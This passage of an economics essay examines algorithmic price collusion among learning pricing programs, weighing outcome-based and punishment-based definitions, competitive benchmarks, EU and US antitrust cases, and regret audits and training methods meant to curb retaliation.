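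Nisan and Zerah prove that an ordinary no-regret guarantee is too weak to rule out high prices, using a market in which buyers always buy from one of the two sellers and the Nash price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in ten rounds out of eleven and 100 in the other, always switching together. Each earns about 9.1 per round, while no single fixed price would have earned more than about 8.6. Neither seller has any regret, yet prices never fall below 10. This pattern takes close coordination. When Nisan and Zerah simulated two common no-regret algorithms in the standard market, both converged to the Nash price. Programs with no swap regret always avoid domination, so two of them cannot sustain such a pattern.

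All these guarantees depend on how the other sellers set their prices. A learner with no swap regret ends near the Nash price against another such learner, but at high prices against a seller that draws its prices from the right fixed distribution. A firm therefore cannot guarantee competitive prices by its choice of algorithm alone.

### Cooperation at an outsider's expense

The payoff tables for Han's dealers omit the investor's losses. When both dealers move from 0.41 to 0.8, they jointly earn 0.39 more and the investor pays 0.39 more. If higher spreads also discourage trading, investors lose more than the dealers gain. In Han's market with ten spreads, an order arrives in every period if both dealers quote 0.1, but only 37 percent of the time if both quote 1.0. Moving from 0.1 to 1.0 raises the dealers' joint profit by about 0.27 per period. Investors who still trade pay about 0.33 more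 per period, and the others lose whatever they would have gained from trading.

Nisan and Zerah point out that spontaneous cooperation would be welcome in other settings, such as autonomous navigation, network routing and resource sharing. Suppose the payoffs of the 0.41/0.8 market were minutes saved by two self-driving cars that can either give way or push ahead, with no one else affected. Cooperation would then save each car 0.4 minutes.

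Programs that learn only from their own rewards would behave the same way in both cases. Nisan and Zerah's theorem applies to any finite game, so two domination-avoiding programs will eventually stop cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma. The end of cooperation would protect investors in the dealers' case, but on the road it would leave each car saving 0.205 minutes instead of 0.4.

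## The case for studying outcomes alone

An investor who pays a spread of 0.8 instead of 0.41 loses the same 0.39 whether the dealers fear retaliation or have simply never learned that undercutting pays. That is the starting point of an argument for studying high prices without asking what keeps them high. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. High prices harm buyers, whatever sustains them.
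2. When sellers cannot see each other's actions, researchers cannot identify punishment, and when sellers have no memory, the idea of punishment does not apply to them.
3. Researchers can measure outcomes against a competitive benchmark.
4. A definition of collusion that requires punishment leaves out markets that harm buyers just as much.

Researchers should therefore study supra-competitive outcomes and leave the mechanism open.

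### How long high prices last

Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but their total loss also depends on how long it lasts. A dealer that explores 1 percent of the time takes about 3,800 periods to learn that undercutting a rival at 0.8 is profitable. By then, investors have lost about 1,480. Two dealers playing grim trigger could keep taking 0.39 from every investor for as long as the market exists.

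High prices may also end because a firm installs better software. Den Boer and colleagues had Q-learning programs compete against Exp3, a simple no-regret algorithm, in the standard market. The table shows each firm's total discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999, scaled so that 0 is Nash pricing and 1 is monopoly pricing.

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.37 | 0.62 |
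| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but if both firms switch from Q-learning to Exp3, each firm's earnings fall from 0.49 to 0.37. The choice of software is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. An effective threat of punishment would have made switching unprofitable, so the Q-learning programs evidently posed none.

Better software does not always lower prices, though. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also analyze a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then chooses how to price. If the second seller earns at least what random pricing would earn it, prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, so a newcomer can push prices up just by pursuing its own profit. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) instead studies what happens when some sellers abandon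 their equilibrium strategies for no-regret learning, and derives upper bounds for that case.

The mechanism also determines which remedies work. If an exchange started publishing every dealer's quotes, a dealer stuck at 0.8 could calculate what 0.41 would have earned and learn to undercut within 19 periods. But dealers who rely on threats would find it easier to catch anyone who undercuts. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a training method that targets these threats. It penalizes programs for changing their behavior in response to past events and gives them artificial experience of deviations that go unpunished. The method could do little about dealer programs without memory, since they already ignore past events.

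A defender of studying outcomes alone can answer that how long high prices last is also an outcome. Researchers can retrain a program or add a new competitor and record how long prices stay high, without identifying the mechanism. That works for changes they can simulate. To predict the effect of an untested change, they need to know why prices are high.

### Punishment that researchers can find

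The claim about punishment covers two different situations. The concept of punishment applies to a frozen program without memory, and such a program does not punish. When programs have memory but cannot observe their rivals' actions, a punishment scheme may exist but is hard to find.

Researchers sometimes do find punishment. Forced deviations provoked retaliation in the share-selling market of *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* and in two of the electricity markets. Training records can also help rule out other mechanisms. The agents in the share-selling market might have avoided competitive trading only because they had never tried it. But the researchers found that the agents had tried trades on both sides of the Nash quantity at every step where they had a choice, and that their joint costs had come close to the Nash level many times.

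Outcomes alone can narrow down the mechanism if researchers vary the information that agents receive. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) does this with agents that sell shares. Agents that received only the time, the current price and their own remaining shares ended up near the Nash cost. A network designed to give more weight to the price made no lasting difference. Once the agents could also use recent prices and their own past trades, costs below the Nash level became much more frequent and persistent. This fits punishment, which requires memory, but agents could also use the same history to estimate how much their rival has left to sell.

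All of this work requires access to the programs and the freedom to rerun the market, and an outsider with only a price record has neither. Researchers with full access have tested only a few deviations, mostly in markets with little noise, and Lee still describes it as disputed whether high prices come from coordination or from poor exploration. Punishment is therefore often unidentified in practice, which is a good reason to measure outcomes first, but not a reason for researchers who have the programs to stop there.

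### Marginal cost or the Nash price

Any measurement of an outcome needs a zero point, and the choice can change the result completely. In the standard market, where marginal cost is 1, the same observed prices give two sets of index values:

| Observed price | Index with the Nash price as 0 | Index with marginal cost as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1.473 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1.600 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
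| 1.775 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 1 |

Two firms that simply respond to each other's prices already charge halfway between marginal cost and the monopoly price. The gap between price and marginal cost is a reasonable measure of how much buyers pay above cost, but a poor measure of what the programs' behavior adds, because part of the gap comes from each firm's own market power.

In an electricity network, market power can account for the whole gap between price and cost. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and the power lines can bring in only 60. Every plant produces at €20 per megawatt-hour, and the price cap is €4,000. If all plants bid their costs, the price is €20. But the only plant inside the town has to supply the remaining 40 megawatts, so it can bid €4,000 and still sell them, whatever the other plants do.

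The town then pays €4,000, or 200 times marginal cost, at a Nash equilibrium. The plants could not charge more even if they all acted together, so 0 and 1 on the collusion index correspond to the same price and the index is undefined. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* uses the mark-up over marginal-cost bidding, which is easy to calculate even here.

Outside a simulation, an observer may not know the sellers' costs. An observer who sees a price of 1.60 in the standard market and assumes a cost of 1 would calculate an index of 0.28. But if the true cost is 1.142, 1.60 is the Nash price. The index also depends on the number of sellers. With four sellers instead of two, the Nash price falls to about 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to about 2.05. A price of 1.45 is slightly below the Nash price for two sellers, but gives an index of 0.16 for four.

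A comparison over time avoids some of these calculations. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites evidence that margins rose in German gasoline duopolies where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Researchers can establish such a rise without knowing the Nash price, but they have to rule out other changes that happened at the same time. The result still doesn't show how competitive the stations were before they adopted the algorithms.

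### Programs that price at random

The menu of prices can also produce a high index. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two programs that pick at random from the usual 15 prices charge 1.699 on average and earn 0.280 each. This is a gain of about 0.50 on the profit scale, even though the programs learn nothing, because most prices on the menu lie above the Nash price. With a menu spread evenly around the Nash price, random pricing earns only 0.172, a gain of about −0.44.

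Trained programs that reach an index of 0.85 on the usual menu have clearly done more than pick at random, but an index of 0.4 would be much weaker evidence of that. Researchers could make these scores easier to interpret by also reporting the score of untrained programs on the same menu, next to the Nash benchmark.

The timing of the measurement also matters. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. Q-learning programs choose almost entirely at random during those periods and take hundreds of thousands more to settle. den Boer and colleagues conclude that the profit gain after learning is almost no guide to whether a firm benefits from using the program. Their criticism is fair when applied to the claim that firms profit, but weaker when applied to the claim that buyers lose, because later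 buyers pay the later prices in full.

### When there are several equilibria

Han's market with quotes of 0.1 and 0.8 has a third equilibrium besides the low and high ones. In it, each dealer chooses at random and quotes 0.8 one time in seven, so the investor pays about 0.114 on average.

Suppose investors pay 0.45 on average. The index is 0.50 if the zero point is the low equilibrium and 0.49 if it is the random equilibrium. If the zero point is the high equilibrium, investors are paying less than the competitive price, and the scale again has zero length because the high equilibrium and the joint-profit maximum are both 0.8.

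A cautious researcher could call an outcome supra-competitive only if every seller earns more than in any Nash equilibrium. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* describes earlier work that used this test in a simple market, but calls it impractical for realistic networks because it requires knowing all the equilibria. If four sellers could each choose among 100 bids, a full search would require clearing the market for 100 million combinations, and it would still miss equilibria in which sellers randomize their bids.

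Equilibria between whole algorithms are even harder to calculate. Den Boer and colleagues note that when firms don't know demand, nobody may be able to work out which algorithms are best responses to each other.

### When sellers can react

Most researchers take their competitive benchmark from the one-period game. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls Nash equilibrium the usual gold standard for competitive outcomes, and Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, defines competitive prices as those of an equilibrium of the one-period game. The restriction to one period is necessary in a repeated market because, if history-dependent strategies counted as competitive, patient firms could charge the monopoly price in equilibrium and still have a collusion index of 0.

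Some markets cannot be divided into separate periods, however. For example, two agents that sell shares over ten steps carry unsold shares from one step to the next. The researcher must decide whether competitors would fix their schedules in advance or adjust them along the way.

In one version of this market, each agent has 100 shares, and every share that either of them sells lowers the price both receive in that step by $0.002 and all later prices by $0.001. The joint minimum is a cost of $13.00 per agent, which they reach by selling ten shares in every step. The market's price rules give quite different competitive benchmarks, depending on how one solves for the equilibrium:

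| Competitive benchmark | Shares each agent sells in step 1 | Cost per agent | Index for agents with a cost of $13.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash schedule for continuous trading, cut into ten steps | 18.9 | $13.66 | 0 |
| Nash schedules for ten steps, fixed in advance | 22.4 | $14.14 | 0.42 |
| Nash equilibrium for ten steps in which agents react | 27.3 | $14.90 | 0.65 |

Agents that can react compete harder. An agent that sells early has less left to sell later, which gives its rival less reason to hurry. The rival slows down, and the first agent gets a better price for its remaining shares. Both agents have this incentive, so both sell faster and their costs rise.

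Koulouris and Campajola use the continuous-trading schedule as their benchmark for this market, while *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* uses an equilibrium in which agents react. Koulouris and Campajola also trained agents that had to commit to a complete schedule before the sale began. These agents finished close to $13.66, which is competitive by the continuous-trading benchmark but more than 40 percent of the way to the joint minimum when measured from the benchmark solved for ten steps.

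A small change to the price rules can have a similar effect. In another version of the market, an agent's order lowers only its own price within a step. The researchers' formula then gives a Nash cost of $11.47, and the joint minimum is $11.00. Agents with fixed schedules ended up with almost the same schedule as the competitive one from the first version of the market, which costs about $11.22 here, for an index of about 0.54. Their costs were again below the Nash cost, so anyone who looked only at costs would say that they cooperated.

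Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the agents treated this schedule as the competitive one because the public price follows the same rule in both versions. To test this, they made one agent follow the schedule and let the other learn, and the learner copied it. Under their price rules, though, the learner could have cut its cost from $11.22 to about $10.78 by selling faster. The copying therefore looks like a learning error, and if the benchmark were adjusted to fit such errors, every program that got stuck would count as competitive.

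### Averages that hide who gains

The collusion index in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) is the average of the two sellers' profit gains. Such an average can hide a very unequal result, as *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) shows with three pairs of profit gains that all average 0.1. The paper instead uses a formula that gives less credit to unequal gains: average their square roots, then square the result. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) looks at the seller with the lowest profit. For two identical sellers, and with negative gains counted as zero in the square-root formula, the measures compare as follows:

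| Profit gains of the two sellers | Plain average | Square-root formula | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 | −0.1 |

The lowest gain is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether both sellers benefit. In some of Lillo and Macrì's pairs, one agent did better than in the Nash equilibrium and the other did worse, and an average would make one agent's success look like cooperation. The split between sellers matters little for assessing harm to buyers, and what buyers pay is a better measure of that harm than either seller's profit.

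Many of these difficulties shrink when researchers compare two treatments in the same market. If programs charge 1.775 under one learning rule and 1.60 under another, the first rule leads to higher prices whichever benchmark is used as the zero point. This comparison fails only if the treatment changes the benchmark itself, for example by adding sellers. Outcome studies are therefore more reliable when they report what raises prices than when they report how collusive a market is.

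### High prices without collusion

A definition based on punishment leaves out harmful cases. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found sellers that charge high prices in equilibrium without any encoded threat, and they suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand to include such cases.

Hartline replies that this outcome is non-competitive but not collusive. Collusion requires both sellers to participate, and in this market one of them only learns the best response to the demand it faces, as any good pricing program should. Only the seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution behaves non-competitively. Hartline adds that a definition of collusion makes sense only if each seller has a reasonable way to avoid colluding, and the learner would have none if this outcome counted as collusion.

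This is a convincing point about the word, but buyers still pay the same prices. Hartline agrees that regulators should care about such markets, though he warns that they may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates a learning rival from one that is naive about pricing.

A definition based on outcomes alone has the opposite defect. It would include the power plant behind a congested line, and sellers whose prices a government has fixed above the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) comes close to such a definition when it states that firms can earn more than Nash profits only by colluding, and then uses their profits to measure how much they collude. But the programs that price at random earn more than Nash profits without colluding, and on that measure they would be half as collusive as a perfect cartel.

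One could narrow the definition by requiring that some seller could gain from cutting its price. This would exclude the power plant, whose high bid is already its best response, but not the random programs or a dealer that has never learned to undercut. To exclude those, the definition would have to include the reason sellers don't cut their prices, and it would then depend on the mechanism again.

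### Research, definition and liability

Supra-competitive outcomes deserve study in their own right because buyers lose money whatever the mechanism, and researchers can often measure the loss before they can explain it. Writers often conflate this claim with the claims that such an outcome is collusion and that sellers should be liable for it, which the argument does not support. Researchers should state the benchmark they use to measure the loss and try at least one other. "Algorithmic cooperation" is a serviceable name for what they study, although it suggests a shared purpose that two programs stuck at high prices do not have.

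The outcome alone is too broad a definition of collusion. According to *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, definitions vary, but many associate collusion with sustained high prices. High prices can have other causes, so a definition based on them alone would group dealers who would retaliate with dealers who would not. But the two groups respond differently when a new competitor arrives or an exchange publishes quotes.

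Even when collusion is defined by punishment, showing that firms collude does not establish that they broke the law. Harrington distinguishes colluding from illegally colluding, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that the law does not generally forbid firms to keep prices high through rewards and punishments alone. Sethi (2026), however, argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that antitrust law covers tacit collusion by algorithms. The economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that without some notion of a threat or an agreement, it is hard for a regulator to object to prices that merely seem wrong.

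Harm to buyers can still justify regulation. Hartline's survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), traces high prices both to programs that learn tit-for-tat and to programs that make statistical mistakes, and notes that a regulator may want to limit the damage in either case. But a market price depends on every seller's program, so no firm controls it alone. If high prices were enough for liability, the learner in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market would be as liable as the seller that exploits it, even though it only looked for its most profitable price.

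## What law and audits can test without proof of punishment

Neither American nor European cartel law makes a firm liable for a high price alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Harrington explains that American and European courts look for a shared understanding among the firms, which American judges call a meeting of minds. The courts also consider how the firms reached that understanding. In almost every successful case, the plaintiffs had evidence that the firms communicated.

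By Harrington's definition, two dealers who play grim trigger at 0.8 are colluding, but two memoryless dealers stuck at 0.8 are not. Cartel law treats both pairs alike if nobody agreed on anything. Harrington concludes that even programs that learn to punish each other do not violate Section 1 if they learn this without human involvement. *Antitrust Law and Coordination Through AI-Based Pricing Technologies* (Schmidt-Kessen and Huffman, 2024) also finds that tacit coordination falls outside the cartel prohibitions of both the US and the EU. The definition of collusion matters more for the EU rules on dominant firms, proposals to change the law, and audits.

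### Shared software in Atlantic City

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The case concerns shared pricing software, not programs that learned independently. The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent non-public prices and occupancy figures to a program called Rainmaker, which used all the hotels' data to recommend a rate to each one. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

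Parallel price rises do not prove an agreement, because competitors may raise prices independently. Plaintiffs without direct evidence also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors may show only that each seller expects the others to match a price cut. In a case involving casino-hotels, the court therefore gave weight to the exchange of confidential data. It also noted that these hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble.

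The court let the complaint proceed because the hotels plausibly followed a common plan, each knowing that the others would not undercut it. It did not ask whether the hotels would have punished a discount. The claim survived even though they could override the software. The court decided only that the allegations are plausible, and it made no finding about how Rainmaker works.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) contrasts this decision with *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels. The legal news service Mealey's summarized that ruling as holding that casinos may independently choose the same pricing tool even if prices rise (*9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if competitors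 allegedly gave the vendor confidential information that it pooled to recommend prices. Programs that learn separately and cannot see each other's quotes do not pool data, so these cases do not cover them.

The Third Circuit could think of no explanation but collusion for hotels that kept rates high while rooms stood empty. When software learns to set prices by trial and error, another explanation is that it learned the wrong value for a lower price. A dealer program stuck at 0.8, for example, passes up a profitable price cut only because the value in its table for the lower quote is too low. Conduct against self-interest is therefore weaker evidence of an agreement when a learning program chose the price than when a manager did.

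### The Airtours conditions

Article 102 of EU competition law can apply without an agreement between firms. It forbids the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold collectively. The test for collective dominance comes from a merger case, *Airtours v Commission* (T-342/99). In 1999 the European Commission blocked Airtours from buying First Choice, a deal that would have left three large tour operators with about 80 percent of the British market for short-haul package holidays. The Commission expected the three to hold back capacity because each would know that if it offered more holidays, the others would too, and the glut would hurt them all.

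The judgment, which the legal database BAILII publishes, sets three conditions for collective dominance:

- **Transparency:** each firm can find out, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
- **Deterrence:** each firm has a lasting reason not to depart from the policy, because the others would respond in a way that removed the benefit.
- **No outside disruption:** competitors and customers cannot undo the result.

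The court annulled the Commission's decision to block the merger of Airtours and First Choice. *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (Agence Europe, 2002) reported that the Commission had failed to show that the three operators would have an incentive to stop competing.

Sellers with hidden actions can still meet the transparency condition if the market price reveals those actions, as it did in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. Dealers who learn only whether they won an order probably cannot meet it, because occasional undercutting is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Dou and colleagues' high-noise traders and Colliard and colleagues' memoryless dealers would also fail the deterrence condition, because neither group retaliates. The Airtours test therefore excludes some of the clearest cases of high prices without punishment, and critics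 fault any definition based on punishment for this reason.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, follow the Airtours judgment on how to prove deterrence. The Commission needs to show only that a credible deterrent exists, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be one. It does not need evidence of a threat or of actual retaliation, which avoids the problem that an effective threat leaves no trace in prices. The standard also means that punishment need not be costly in Dorner's sense, so the prospect that a dealer would answer an undercut with its ordinary competitive quote could count as a deterrent. A forced-deviation test on the firms' own programs could supply evidence of the deterrent, but a record of stable high prices could not.

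In the guidelines, the European Commission also says that software from platforms or other third parties may help even dissimilar firms coordinate, and that artificial intelligence may make opaque markets easier to observe. The Commission has rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination, but it thinks algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Software can process signals faster, but it cannot recover information that the signals lack. If a coin toss decides tied orders, a program is no better able than a person to tell why a firm missed an order.

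Collective dominance is not illegal in itself, so an authority must also show abuse. The guidelines cover abuses that exclude competitors, but the Commission applies the same principles of dominance to excessive prices. An authority could therefore challenge a high price directly, but only after showing that the sellers could monitor and deter each other.

### Whether a court can order firms to compete

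Lawyers argued about tacit coordination long before firms used learning software. In Schmidt-Kessen and Huffman's account, Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a firm with few rivals acts rationally and independently when it takes their reactions into account. He thought a court could not sensibly order the firm to ignore those reactions, and that an effective order would amount to price control. He still favoured legislation to curb market power, and he did not extend his objection to firms that take steps to remove uncertainty about each other's prices.

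Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms need similar products and reliable knowledge of each other's prices to coordinate, and that they bring about these conditions through voluntary acts that courts can forbid. As a judge in 2010, however, he wrote that Section 1 forbids sellers from agreeing not to compete but does not require them to compete. His 1969 remedy would do little about sellers whose quotes are already hidden, since there may be no exchange of information to stop.

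In his 2013 book *Competition Policy and Price Fixing*, Louis Kaplow argues for targeting coordinated price elevation, whether or not the firms communicated. He objects that a rule based on communication can miss the most harmful markets, where coordination is so easy that firms don't need to talk. His approach would cover two grim-trigger dealers, but whether it would cover the stuck dealers depends on what "coordinated" means. If high prices alone were enough, the rule would also catch ordinary market power. Otherwise, a court would again have to find out why prices were high.

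Harrington would prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright because they support supra-competitive prices through rewards and punishments. Courts look for communication that reveals a manager's strategy because it exists only in the manager's head, but a program's strategy is in its code. Authorities could therefore establish a violation by reading the code or by feeding data to the program and recording its prices, without having to prove an agreement or an intention to collude. To find out which rules to prohibit, Harrington suggests training programs in simulated markets and comparing the rules that emerge with high prices to those that emerge with competitive ones.

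This partly answers Turner. A court can order a firm to remove a rival's price from its program's inputs, although it cannot make a manager forget that price. Hidden quotes make it harder to inspect a program for punishment. Suppose an inspector feeds a dealer's program five missed orders, and the program lowers its quote. This could be punishment, but a dealer with no competitors might use the same instruction in its code, because missed orders could also mean that clients have become less willing to pay.

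### A regret audit, step by step

An auditor can check whether a seller's prices made sense given the demand it faced, without determining whether punishment occurred. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed such a test in 2024, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang refined it in 2025. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, the test uses only data that the seller's algorithm collects while in use.

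The test measures regret, the profit a seller missed by not choosing differently. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* defines the simplest version, after $n$ rounds, as

$$\text{regret} = \max_p \frac{\pi_1(p) + \dots + \pi_n(p)}{n} \;-\; \frac{\pi_1(p_1) + \dots + \pi_n(p_n)}{n}.$$

$\pi_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, and $p_t$ is the price the seller chose in that round. The formula compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price. Both versions of the audit instead require low swap regret, which compares each price the seller used with the best replacement for that price. Nisan and Zerah's two sellers, who switch together between 10 and 100, fail this test even though they have no regret by the formula. If one of them had charged about 95 in the rounds when both charged 100, it would have earned about 94 in those rounds instead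 of 50.

For a dealer, the audit would work roughly as follows:

1. The dealer provides a log of its quotes, the probability with which its program chose each quote, and the resulting sales. The auditor does not need its rival's quotes.
2. The auditor estimates what other quotes would have earned from the periods in which the program happened to try them. If it tried 0.41 one time in a hundred, each result counts a hundredfold.
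3. For each quote that the dealer used, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement and adds up the missed profit.
4. If the auditor does not know the dealer's costs, it repeats the calculation for every reasonable cost and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The dealer passes if this figure is below a set tolerance, after an allowance for sampling error.

Two dealers who always quote 0.8 in the 0.41/0.8 market each earn 0.4 per period but could have earned 0.41, so their regret is 0.01. The investor overpays by 0.39 per period. Regret measures the seller's missed profit, not the buyer's loss, so the auditor needs a very small tolerance. If a coin toss decides ties, a dealer that quotes 0.8 earns either nothing or 0.8, and the auditor needs about 6,400 periods for a regret of 0.01 to be twice the sampling error.

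Uncertainty about costs is a more serious problem. If serving a client cost only 0.02, matching at 0.8 and undercutting at 0.41 would both earn 0.39, and the dealers would have no regret. In the standard market, a firm that charges 1.775 against a rival at the same price could justify its price by claiming a cost of about 1.35 instead of 1. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recognize that sellers could pass the audit by overstating their costs, and suggest limiting it to costs reasonable for the industry. An auditor might well reject a false cost of 1.35, but probably not one of 0.02.

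The seller also has to experiment. The 2024 version worked only if the program sometimes tried every price at random. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the highest regret that the data allow. A dealer that always quotes the competitive 0.41 and wins half the orders could then fail, because its log does not rule out that 0.8 would also have won half. The burden is small in this case, since eleven trials at 0.8 without an order would show with 95 percent confidence that 0.41 earns more, and would lose about 2.3 in profit.

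### High prices that pass the audit

A dealer that passes the test could not have gained much by replacing any of its quotes, given its rivals' actual prices and treating each period separately. Its prices may still be high. The table applies the test to cases from earlier experiments, assuming accurate data, known costs and a tolerance below 0.01.

| Seller | Profit per period | Profit from the best replacement | Result |
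|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger dealer at 0.8, could quote 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Fails |
| Memoryless dealer stuck at 0.8, could quote 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Fails |
| Dealer at 0.8, could only quote 0.1 instead | 0.40 | 0.10 | Passes |
| Learner facing a seller with a fixed price distribution | 0.37 | 0.37 | Passes |
| Seller with that fixed distribution | 0.37 | Almost 1 | Fails |

The grim-trigger dealer and the stuck dealer get the same result, so the auditor doesn't need to tell them apart. Courthoud's retraining test, by contrast, would flag only the stuck dealer. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, the learner passes the audit and the seller that exploits it fails, which fits Hartline's view of that market. An auditor that checked only the learner would miss the problem.

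Sellers can also pass the audit while charging high prices that come from market power. The power plant behind a congested line earns the most by bidding €4,000, so it has no regret. If every seller passes, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by departing from its part of the pattern. In the standard market, Nisan and Zerah's result implies prices close to the Nash equilibrium price, but it does not guarantee low prices where the equilibrium price is high.

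Matched experiments could also mislead the auditor. If two dealers drew their random trials from the same sequence of numbers, they would always try 0.41 together, as identical UCB programs do. Neither log would contain evidence that undercutting is profitable, and both dealers would appear to have chosen well. The auditor would have to check that the trials were independent, and could not do this from one dealer's log alone.

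Regret audits supply the workable order that Turner thought courts lacked. The order would require a firm to price as if today's price had no effect on its rivals' prices tomorrow. Turner might still object to its substance, because a firm would have to undercut its rivals even when it correctly expects a price war to follow. The simple test also assumes that today's choice does not affect future profits in other ways. An agent that sells 100 shares over ten steps violates this assumption, because selling a share now leaves fewer to sell later.

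*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* defends such audits against rules that try to suppress information exchange between algorithms, including recent laws in California and New York. It proves that in some games, learners with no swap regret inevitably generate useful information through their play, and concludes that rules against all such information are incompatible with good learning. This is a fair warning about very broad bans, but the proof constructs special games, and learners in the standard market can end up close to Nash prices. The proof also gives little reason to let hotels pool confidential occupancy data, which is a different kind of exchange from learning through one's own profits.

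### Training programs not to retaliate

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* notes that audits detect collusion only after it has happened. Its own method, CURB, changes how programs learn, and it assumes that punishment is what keeps prices high. During training, a program receives its profit minus a penalty:

$$\text{reward} = \text{profit} - \lambda \times d.$$

The number $d$ measures how differently the program behaves after a rival cooperates than after the rival defects. It is 0 if the program chooses its prices with the same probabilities in both cases, and 1 if the prices it might choose in one case don't overlap with those in the other. A grim-trigger dealer that quotes 0.8 after cooperation and 0.41 after an undercut has a $d$ of 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

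The paper proves that, with a large enough penalty, no simple penal code that relies on punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. In simulations, CURB substantially reduced collusion both when firms set prices and when they set quantities, and it also worked with neural-network programs in the price-setting market. The simulations are more useful evidence than the theorem, which covers only programs that have learned a full equilibrium with punishments. Almost none of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited had learned one.

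The penalty can also discourage ordinary competition. In the standard market, a firm that responds to a rival's cut to 1.70 by charging 1.57 maximizes its current profit, but it incurs the penalty because it changed its behaviour after a defection. A program that always charges the Nash price does not incur it.

CURB also requires programs to observe their competitors' actions. The proof allows some errors in deciding whether a rival defected, but the error rate must be less than half the smallest value of $d$ that an effective punishment can produce, so it can never reach 50 percent. Suppose a coin toss decides ties, a rival undercuts 1 percent of the time, and a dealer treats every missed order as a defection. About 98 percent of the defections the dealer records will be lost coin tosses. The regret audit avoids this problem because the auditor never has to decide whether the rival undercut.
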